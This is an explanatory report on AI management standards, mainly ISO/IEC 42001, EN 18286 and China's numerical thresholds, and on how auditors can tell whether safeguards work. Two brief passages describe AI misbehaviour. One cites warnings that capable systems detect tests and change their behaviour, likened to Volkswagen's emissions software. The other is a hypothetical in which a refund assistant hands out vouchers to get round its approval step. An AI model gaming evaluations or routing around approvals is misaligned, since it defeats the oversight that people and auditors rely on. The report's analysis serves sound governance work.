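# Safeguards in AI management standards: what they can require and how to tell whether the safeguards work

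## What an AI management standard is and what its certificate covers

An AI management standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence: who is responsible for each system, how staff assess risks, what records they keep and how managers check the results. An outside company can audit the organisation and issue a certificate if it meets these requirements. The main standard of this kind is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. ISO (2023) calls it the world's first AI management system standard. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, whatever its size or sector.

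Certified companies show the certificate to customers and regulators as evidence that they handle AI responsibly. The certificate is evidence about the organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a level of safety that the AI system itself must reach.

### Managing an organisation and testing a product

A management system consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation sets aims and checks that it meets them. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, dates from 1987, and ISO launched its latest edition in September 2026 (Wright, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard*, 2026). ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management, shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with both, so a company that already runs a certified security system can extend it to AI instead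 of starting afresh. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, describes 42001 as a sibling of 27001 under a common template.

For example, an invented firm with 300 employees sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. The assistant can issue refunds and handles 200,000 conversations a month. It runs on a language model that the firm buys from a larger company.

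ISO's method for running a management system is a loop called Plan-Do-Check-Act. At the refund firm, managers first identify wrongful refunds as a risk and decide that an employee must approve any refund above €100 (plan). Engineers build the approval step and support staff start using it (do). An analyst then counts the wrongful refunds that still get through, and a colleague from another department reviews the approval records (check). If too many wrongful refunds get through, managers lower the limit or replace the approval step with something better (act), and the loop starts again.

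Under a product standard, by contrast, a laboratory tests the product itself. A bicycle helmet, for example, must absorb a blow of a given force. A product standard for the refund assistant might set a maximum share of wrongful refunds in a fixed series of test conversations. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such limit, and ISO presents it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical systems such as robotaxis, states that conformity with 42001 does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure.

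There are good reasons for this approach. A test result applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. If the supplier updates the language model, the refund assistant's earlier score is out of date, but a firm with a working management system should notice the change and test again. The same standard can also serve a hospital, a bank and a software company. However, two firms can both conform to it even if one firm's assistant pays out ten times as many wrongful refunds as the other's.

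### The structure of ISO/IEC 42001

The binding requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and are marked by the word "shall". They take up only about twelve pages in the text that iTeh Standards published as *Information technology* (2023).

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to work out which laws apply to it, what interested parties expect of it, and what its own role is. The refund firm has at least two roles, since it provides the assistant to shops and is a customer of the model company. The organisation must also set the boundary of its management system, which determines what an auditor will later examine. Clause 5 requires top management to set an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities.

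Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what is specific to AI. The organisation must:

- set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
- assess its AI risks by a method that gives consistent results when staff repeat it;
- choose safeguards, and get management's approval for the plan and for the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place;
- assess what each system could do to individuals, groups and societies, foreseeable misuse included.

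The organisation sets its own criteria. Managers at the refund firm could decide to tolerate 50 wrongful refunds a month, or 500, because the standard specifies no limit.

The remaining clauses cover putting the plan into practice. Clause 7 deals with staff competence, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat its risk and impact assessments. Clause 9 requires monitoring and measurement, internal audit and a review by management. Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct any nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) and to keep improving.

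Annex A of the standard lists 38 safeguards, which ISO calls controls, in four pages, and Annex B gives 25 pages of guidance on putting them in place. ISO labels both annexes "normative", meaning that they form part of the requirements, but the organisation has some discretion in applying them. It must compare its own safeguards with Annex A to make sure that it has missed nothing necessary. It may leave out a listed safeguard if it records the reason in a document called the Statement of Applicability, and it may add safeguards of its own. Under clause 6, it need only "consider" the guidance in Annex B. Two further annexes, which are purely informative, list possible objectives and sources of risk and discuss use of the standard in particular sectors.

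The Annex A controls fall into nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition, confirms the counts because Annex B follows the same numbering.

| Group | Controls | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | A written AI policy that fits the organisation's other policies, and regular reviews of it |
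| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Clear roles for AI work, and a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing power and people that each system depends on |
| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | A documented process for working out how a system affects individuals, groups and society |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Aims and processes for development, then specification, design records, testing, release, monitoring, technical documents and event logs |
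| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | How the organisation acquires, checks, prepares and traces its data |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | What users and outsiders learn about a system and its incidents, and how they can report problems |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes and aims for responsible use, and keeping each system to its intended use |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Who is responsible for what among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers |

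Fourteen of the 38 controls concern building and running the system or handling its data (A.6 and A.7). The other 24 are mostly about policy, people, paperwork and relations with outsiders. Even the more technical controls describe activities rather than results. NIST, the US standards institute, matched the items of its own AI risk framework to the final draft of 42001. It paired the item that the system "is demonstrated to be safe" before deployment with event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and the repeated risk assessment of clause 8. An organisation could do all four diligently and find that its system is unsafe.

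### Who writes, who audits and who checks the auditors

ISO and IEC write the standard through a joint subcommittee on AI, in which national standards bodies take part. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates. The refund firm buys the text, builds its management system, audits itself, and then hires a certification body. The certification body's auditors examine the management system, and the certification body decides whether to certify it.

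An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. For AI, it can use a dedicated rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. In Britain the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through international agreements. According to *News Updates May 2026* (2026) from NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, these agreements allow certificates from the bodies it has approved to be accepted abroad. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which used to run the agreements for management systems, closed on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over. Unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so a buyer who receives a certificate should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

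A certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year (Dhiman, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). To renew it, the organisation goes through another full audit. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 that covered four services, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The 2024 certificate did not cover Amazon's other AI services, so customers using those could not have relied on it.

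### The current edition and the number of certificates

No revision of ISO/IEC 42001 appears to be under way. ISO's public work list for the subcommittee shows the 2023 edition as published, with no amendment or second edition in preparation. Two companion documents are in preparation: ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing 42001, and ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for designing schemes that assess AI systems.

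"EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026" is the European adoption of the 2023 text, though a buyer may mistake it for a new edition. Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates the adoption to 18 March 2026, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the requirements and guidance are unchanged. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law. For that, the EU must cite the standard in its Official Journal. The European candidate written with the EU's AI Act in mind is a different document, EN 18286.

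It is harder to establish how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) describes the ISO Survey as an annual count of certificates from accredited certification bodies. The most recent year in IAF CertSearch's *ISO Survey*, part of the global database of accredited certificates, is 2024. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists sixteen standards for that year, including ISO 9001 with 1,474,118 certificates and ISO/IEC 27001 with 96,709, but it does not list ISO/IEC 42001.

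Even the figures that do exist need careful reading. GlobalSTD gives 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates for 2023, and growth of 76% in a year is hard to believe for a standard that old. A change in who reported their certificates probably explains most of it. The IAF CertSearch database also has gaps. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, does not require certification bodies to use it, and warned them in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that even voluntary publication there may be inadmissible under accreditation law.

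Accreditation bodies announce which certifiers they approve, and these announcements suggest a young market. The Standards Council of Canada had accredited its first certification body for 42001 by September 2025, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). UKAS accredited its first, BSI, that November (BSI, 2025). In September 2026 the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had only four accredited certifiers, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026). *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Any claim about how certification has affected AI safety therefore rests on very little experience.

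### Does the safeguard exist, do people use it, does it work?

Suppose an auditor wants to judge the refund firm's rule that an employee must approve any refund above €100. The auditor can check whether the safeguard exists by looking at the written rule and the matching software setting, which takes a few minutes. Checking whether people use it takes longer. The approval records should show who approved what and when, and every refund above €100 should have a named approver. To judge whether the safeguard works, the auditor needs to know whether the firm pays out fewer wrongful refunds than it would without the rule.

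These answers can easily differ. The rule may be in the staff handbook even though the engineers have never switched on the approval step. Or the step may run every day with perfect records, but employees approve each request within four seconds, and customers have learned to split a false €300 claim into four €75 claims. Conversely, an engineer might have blocked refunds to accounts less than a day old, which stops a good deal of fraud, and never written it down. An auditor could record a nonconformity even though this safeguard works, because the standard requires the organisation to document the safeguards it relies on.

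The standard allows for the possibility that a safeguard will fail. A note to its definition of a control, in iTeh Standards' text, reads: "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Good records can show that the activities took place, but they are weak evidence of the results, and only the results show whether a safeguard lowers the risk for which the firm chose it.

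ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to plan how it will evaluate the effectiveness of its actions, and clause 9 requires it to monitor and measure. But the organisation chooses the method and the acceptable level of results itself, so an auditor can confirm that the refund firm has evaluated its approval rule without confirming that the rule prevents wrongful refunds. Reading a few conversations would not confirm this either. If one in 10,000 conversations ends in a wrongful refund, the firm pays 20 wrongful refunds a month, and an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has about one chance in 200 of seeing one.

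## How a standard can require a safeguard without naming a technique

This gap between evaluating a safeguard and knowing that it works comes from how ISO/IEC 42001 words its requirements. Whoever drafts a requirement must decide what the organisation has to show. Under a process requirement, the organisation must have a procedure that people follow, whatever the result. Under a performance requirement, it must achieve a stated, testable result by any method it chooses. Under a prescriptive requirement, it must use a named technique or design.

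### One safeguard in three forms

Suppose a committee wants firms like the refund firm to stop wrongful refunds. It could write any of these:

- Process: "The organisation shall follow a documented procedure for preventing wrongful refunds, review the results every quarter and record what it changes."
- Performance: "The assistant shall pay a wrongful refund in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations in any month."
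- Prescriptive: "An employee shall approve every refund above €100 before the assistant pays it."

The approval rule is the easiest of these to audit. The auditor requests a €101 refund from a test account and checks whether the payment stops. The committee has written one threshold into the text for all shops, whether they sell socks or watches. As before, split claims and careless approvals can defeat the rule. If one conversation in 20 leads to a refund above €100, the firm has 10,000 requests a month to approve, which takes about 330 hours at two minutes each. The rule also dates quickly, because an automated check might one day catch more false claims than tired employees do, and the firm would still have to pay for those hours.

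The firm may use employees, a fraud filter or a better language model to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. The committee again sets the threshold, and it has to defend a number that allows this firm 20 wrongful refunds a month whether each costs €5 or €5,000. The auditor needs a trustworthy count, which depends on how the standard defines a wrongful refund and how large a sample someone checks. A firm could cheat by relabelling doubtful payments as goodwill, or by closing each conversation halfway and opening a new one, which doubles the number of conversations and halves the rate. It could also set the assistant to refuse every refund, including those owed to honest customers, and get a perfect score. To prevent that, the committee also needs to limit the share of rightful refunds that the assistant refuses. The limit on wrongful refunds ages fairly well because it does not depend on any technique,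 though a fixed set of test conversations would become outdated as fraudsters change their methods.

Performance requirements also create an incentive to cheat on the test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an official emissions test and fully switched on the exhaust controls only during the test. AI systems may behave this way without anyone programming them to. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, warn that the most capable systems are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it.

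For the process requirement, the auditor reads the procedure and the minutes of the quarterly reviews, then checks that the changes recorded in the minutes were made in the software. The firm sets its own threshold, so if managers meet for ten minutes, note 200 wrongful refunds and write "no change needed", an auditor who finds 200 far too many may have no requirement to cite against them. But the wording should rarely need updating, because it would still make sense if the firm replaced its language model, its approval step and its whole product.

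Real standards mix these forms, and any of them can be more or less detailed. "Keep event logs" names only a type of safeguard, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 is about that detailed. "Record the time, amount and approver of every refund" is more detailed, and requiring a particular file format would be more detailed still. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, names more of the technical safeguards than Annex A does.

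Lawmakers sometimes require a result without specifying a number or a technique. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not intended for this if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. The preamble mentions data cleaning, refusal training and output filters, but only as examples. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This requirement changes as the state of the art advances, but a provider cannot know in advance how much reduction is sufficient. An auditor has to judge this during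 the audit, without waiting for a court to decide.

### The drafting rules behind the choice

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* require ISO and IEC committees to express requirements, whenever possible, in terms of "performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". In the Directives' example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. The performance version sets the strength and stability the table must have when tested, so the manufacturer may use three legs, or steel. The rule is meant to leave manufacturers free to find better solutions. The Directives also warn that a committee that writes only about performance may omit an important feature.

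Another rule limits a committee to requirements that someone can objectively verify, which excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A committee therefore could not copy the EU's "sufficiently reduce" into a product standard without saying how to measure the reduction.

Governments accepted a similar rule for trade reasons. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires members to base technical regulations on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate" (Article 2.8), and its code of good practice contains the same provision for standards bodies. A design rule can shut out foreign competitors even if that is not its stated purpose. For example, a standard that named one company's fraud filter would exclude rival filters. The agreement covers goods, not services, so it may not apply directly to an online refund assistant,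 but ISO's committees work under the same principle whatever the subject.

These two drafting rules are hard to satisfy together for AI. A committee should ask for results, but it may ask only for what someone can verify, and many AI risks have no agreed test. Someone can, however, verify whether an organisation has a procedure and follows it. That partly explains why a standard for every sector and every kind of AI consists mostly of process requirements, even though the Directives favour performance. ISO/IEC 42001 also takes much of its wording from the common template for management systems, which includes less precise terms than a product standard could use. For example, top management must set a policy that is "appropriate" to the organisation's purpose, and the auditor has to judge what is appropriate.

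### When it makes sense to regulate management

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind process requirements in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing an output, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. It can require a technology at the acting stage. It can set a limit on the output, such as the level of bacteria in a food product. Or it can require the firm to plan by identifying its own hazards, choosing its own safeguards and monitoring them. Their examples of required planning come from food safety, industrial safety and pollution control.

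Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best choice depends on how similar the firms are and how well the regulator can measure the output. If the firms are similar, one technology may suit them all. If the regulator can measure the output at a reasonable cost, it can set a limit and let each firm choose how to meet it. Required planning is most useful where firms differ widely and outputs are hard to measure, because each firm knows its own operations far better than the regulator does. But they warn that a regulator that knows too little to name a technique or a limit may also know too little to tell a good plan from a bad one.

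Some evidence suggests that required planning can change results. Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 US manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that required such planning for toxic chemicals. Releases of these chemicals fell more at plants subject to the rules. These rules were legal duties, however, and a voluntary certificate may have a weaker effect.

Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), he and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They prefer flexible "leashes", meaning duties on firms to manage the risks of their own systems, with human oversight.

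AI varies widely, but some of its outputs are not hard to measure. The refund firm can count wrongful refunds after shops complain. It would struggle to measure whether its assistant makes elderly customers give up on valid claims. The theory therefore supports a performance requirement for wrongful refunds and a process requirement for the effect on elderly customers.

A process requirement lets the firm set its own threshold for each kind of error, so the firm's incentives matter too. Wrongful refunds cost the shops money, and the shops pay the firm, so the firm has reason to guard against them. If the assistant turns away honest customers, the shops save money and the customers bear the loss, so the firm has a reason to set a lax threshold for that error.

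### A standard with numbers

China has taken a more numerical approach. GB/T 45654-2025, its national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but a company that must register a public chatbot with the authorities has good reason to follow it. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Anyone applying the national standard should take the figures from its current text, but TC260-003 shows what requirements of this kind look like:

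| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
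| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An auditor could repeat each of these checks and get a clear pass or fail. Together, the two limits on refusals also stop a provider from meeting both by making its product useless, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the refusal test but fail badly on the questions it should answer. A committee writing a limit for wrongful refunds could use the same idea.

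A model passes the TC260-003 test even if 100 of its 1,000 sampled answers are unacceptable, and the standard gives no reason for setting the threshold at 90%. The provider also builds the bank of at least 2,000 test questions, so it could train the model on similar ones. TC260-003 calls for regular updates to the bank, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. It also prescribes a technique, a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which was already dated in 2024 because language models can express a forbidden idea without using any listed word.

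A numerical threshold also measures only the risks that the standard defines. TC260-003 lists 31, which include discrimination and breaches of privacy but also political content such as incitement to subvert state power. A chatbot that openly discussed the 1989 protests in Beijing could score lower as a result. The pass rate makes conformity easy to verify, but whether a high score means that the service is safe depends on which answers count as unacceptable.

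### EN 18286 and the layers beneath it

Since 1985, EU product law has stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, European standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

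EN 18286:2026 is the first such standard for the AI Act. It sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, links the standard especially to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Refunds to online shoppers are not among the Act's high-risk uses, so the refund firm would probably not need this standard for its assistant. If the firm also sold a tool that ranks job applicants, that tool would probably count as high-risk and Article 17 would apply.

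The draft that the two bodies circulated for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dates from October 2025 and has these main clauses:

| Clause in the October 2025 draft | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 4 Quality management system | Identifying the legal requirements, scope, strategy for compliance, documents |
| 5 Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authorities |
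| 6 Planning | Risks to the quality system itself, quality objectives |
| 7 Support | Resources, competence, communication |
| 8 Product realization | Risks, life-cycle stages, design, verification and validation, data, environmental sustainability, product documents |
| 9 Operation and control | Deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents, nonconformities |
| 10 Performance evaluation | Review, improvement, planning of changes |

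These clauses fill about 29 pages, compared with about 12 for clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001. More than half of these pages are in clauses 8 and 9, which cover the product from design to use. The draft also defines quality as compliance with all the requirements of the AI Act that apply to providers, which differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

That definition reduces the provider's freedom. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation may leave out a listed safeguard if it records a reason. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft by adamleonsmith, says the European drafters could not allow this because a standard that supports the Act may not let providers pick from a list of controls as they see fit. It adds that, as early as May 2024, the EU's AI Office had suggested that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act. The draft has an annex that matches its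 clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard can reuse some of its work.

Even so, EN 18286 consists largely of process requirements. For example, a provider of the job-ranking tool must have a procedure for verification and validation. Separate standards are meant to supply the detail on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act itself requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to declare the level in the instructions for use. The people writing each layer can leave the choice of a number to the next, and if none of them sets one, the provider chooses it. ANEC, CEN-CENELEC's consumer partner, takes a more favourable view. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as translating legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified".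 Verifying the processes benefits consumers, though they will probably care more about whether the tool ranks them fairly.

The supporting standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The other standards for high-risk AI were still in development at that point.

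The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, citing missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

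The gap affects some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess its own product, without an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only where harmonised standards or official "common specifications" also cover all the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 alone falls far short of covering them all.

### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

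Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what the citation of EN 18286 achieves. Article 40(1) of the AI Act grants high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with "Section 2" of the chapter on high-risk AI, which sets the requirements for the system itself in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 serves Article 17, on quality management, which is in Section 3 and so, read literally, falls outside the presumption. The preamble to the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies is similarly narrow, describing the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

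There are also good arguments for the wider reading. The Commission's request covered Article 17, as its reply to the Ombudsman confirms, and it would be odd for the Commission to request, review and cite a harmonised standard that had no legal effect on its main subject. The 2026 amendment adds a paragraph to Article 40(2) that asks for further standards to facilitate "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in both Section 2 and Section 3. Lawmakers evidently thought a presumption could apply to Section 3, but they left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged. adamleonsmith had written that the draft would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17, and that caution still seems justified.

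The wider reading fits the lawmakers' purpose better, but only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. On either reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 has strong evidence that it meets Article 17. The dispute affects who has the burden of proof if an authority disagrees. A presumption would require the authority to show that the provider's quality system falls short of the law, rather than requiring the provider to show that it complies.

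### Do process requirements leave results unassured?

Critics object that an organisation can meet every process requirement and still produce bad results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's high-risk rules and NIST's risk framework. They scored ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance, life-cycle coverage and credibility, but "none" on impact. An organisation could satisfy these three instruments, they write, "yet still deliver a product of no measurable benefit" to its users. They compare AI with cars. Buyers trust a car, they argue, because it has passed tests and someone records what goes wrong on the road, and the manufacturer's good procedures would not be enough.

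They make their case most fully about benefits, but a standard for managing risk does not guarantee benefits. The refund firm's approval rule could prevent fraud whether or not customers like the assistant. The objection is stronger when applied to harm, because the firm could meet a pure process requirement by following its procedure every quarter, even while wrongful refunds double. Papakonstantinou and colleagues' scores are better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement, because they did the scoring themselves from published documents and also argue for a new kind of certification based on outcomes.

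Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) object to process requirements for a different reason in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Regulators usually expect a firm to run a loop much like Plan-Do-Check-Act, which assumes that people in the firm can foresee what might go wrong and control it. But an AI agent chooses how to reach its goal, so its actions can surprise the firm that uses it. The knowledge needed to foresee those actions may also be spread among the companies that built the model, adapted it and sold it, and some risks arise only when those companies' components interact.

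The refund assistant shows how this could happen. Suppose the firm also lets it issue shopping vouchers, and the assistant learns that a €300 voucher satisfies an angry customer without waiting for an employee. Nobody planned for this, so the refund procedure doesn't mention vouchers, and they don't go through the approval step. A performance requirement would do better if it limited all unjustified payments, because the firm would then exceed the limit however the assistant had bypassed the approval step. But someone still has to think of the right result to measure, since a limit on wrongful refunds alone wouldn't cover the vouchers either.

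People usually defend process requirements by saying that many AI risks have no agreed thresholds, so a committee that wrote numbers would be inventing them. This is plainly right for some risks. Researchers have several definitions of a fair hiring tool, and a tool generally cannot satisfy all of them when groups differ in the outcome it predicts. Catastrophes are too rare for a committee to base a threshold on how often they happen. Even Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that no mature, widely adopted set of measures exists for the benefits they want certifiers to verify.

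This defence does not hold in every case. Wrongful refunds can be counted, and so can missed tumours in a set of scans whose diagnoses are known. The Chinese figures show that a committee can set thresholds without waiting for consensus, although the result may look arbitrary. A standard could also take a middle course between setting an industry-wide number and leaving everything to the firm. It could require the refund firm to define a wrongful refund, commit to a limit before it starts counting, have someone independent do the count, and give the result to the shops that buy the assistant. The firm would still choose the limit, but a shop could compare it with a competitor's. The AI Act's duty to declare a system's accuracy is a step in this direction.

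The objection therefore holds for process requirements on their own, and it is strongest where a result can be measured but the standard does not require it. The defence holds for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. A standard that covers both kinds of risk needs more than one form of requirement.

### Who gets to write the requirement

Committees decide which of these forms to use, and in Europe their decisions can have legal effect. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards are developed. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, along with minutes and working documents. It relied on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

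The European Commission answered that standard-setting is a private, consensus-based activity, and that it does not interfere with the technical content as long as the standards follow EU law and match the legal requirements. It had told the group earlier that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But it does watch the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025.

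The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and issued a series of suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the standards bodies. Committees are still drafting the standards on accuracy, data and human oversight, and whether those standards set a number or a procedure will determine what auditors can check.

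## Choosing which safeguards apply: scope, risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the choice of safeguards to the organisation. Under Clauses 4 and 6, the organisation decides which systems to cover, assesses the risks, picks safeguards, checks them against Annex A, writes down the result and has a manager accept the remaining risk. If the refund firm overlooks a serious risk here, it can carry out every later step properly and still do nothing about that risk.

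### Drawing the scope (clause 4.3)

Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to set the boundaries of its management system and put them in writing. The organisation must consider its legal duties, its contracts and the people with a stake in its work, but the system can cover a single product, a department or the whole company. If the refund firm also sold the tool that ranks job applicants, it could put only the refund assistant in scope, or both products.

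Starting with one product is cheaper. The certification body needs less time for a small scope, the risk assessors know the product well, and the firm can add the ranking tool later. However, the two products probably share engineers, databases and suppliers, so the boundary between them may exist only in the scope document. A wider scope also involves more senior people. Under the definitions that iTeh Standards reproduces, if the scope covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who direct that part. If only the refund assistant is in scope, the head of that product could approve the AI policy without the chief executive seeing it.

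If the firm can't prepare both products at once, it should start with the one that could do more harm. That is probably the ranking tool, since a bad ranking can lose someone a job. A firm that mainly wants a certificate quickly has a reason to start with the less harmful product instead.

Certifiers have some duty to prevent this. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for assessing certification bodies, reproduces the relevant rules from ISO/IEC 42006. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks "relevant to the AI system", so the refund firm can't have the assistant certified while leaving out the team that rewrites its instructions every week. The rule doesn't clearly stop the firm from leaving out the ranking tool, which is a different system. The certifier must also ensure that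 the risk assessment covers connections to services outside the scope, such as shared databases and outsourced work, so the firm can't leave the language model out of the assessment just because another company runs it.

ServiceNow, a business software company, announced its certificate in December 2025 and gave the scope in a footnote to *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025). The certificate covers the management system behind ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that run on the company's own models or those of other companies. It applies to ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", under version 1.0 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 22 August 2025. The footnote doesn't mention the role of AI customer, so the certificate may not cover AI tools that ServiceNow buys for its own staff, such as those for screening job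 applicants.

### Scoring the risks (clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2)

ISO/IEC 42001 does not define high or unacceptable risk, so the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses any risks. Dhiman notes that the definition has to come from the context, a contract or the law.

Clause 6.1.2 then requires the organisation to identify risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. For each risk, the organisation assesses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and estimates the risk's realistic likelihood "where applicable". It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.

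The refund firm chooses a common method and scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. For likelihood, 1 means a chance below 1% in the coming year, 2 means 1% to 10%, 3 means 10% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 90%, and 5 means above 90%. Severity runs from a nuisance (1) to lasting harm or losses in the millions (5). Staff multiply the two numbers, and managers decide that a score of 10 or more is unacceptable. The first scoring, before any safeguards, looks like this:

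| Risk in the coming year | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds cost the shops more than €50,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| A fault exposes thousands of customers' addresses and orders | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The assistant refuses more than 1 in 50 valid claims | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Only one of these six ratings, the likelihood of 5 in the first row, rests on much data. Shops reported about 200 wrongful refunds a month last year, averaging €40 each, or €96,000 over the year. The other five ratings are judgements, as are the boundaries of the scale and the limit of 10.

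The data leak has never happened, so its likelihood is a guess, and few people could defend choosing 11% over 9%. But that choice changes how the leak ranks. If an engineer estimates 9%, the likelihood rating is 2, the risk score is 10 and the leak comes second. If a colleague estimates 11%, the rating rises to 3, the score rises to 15 and the leak ties for first.

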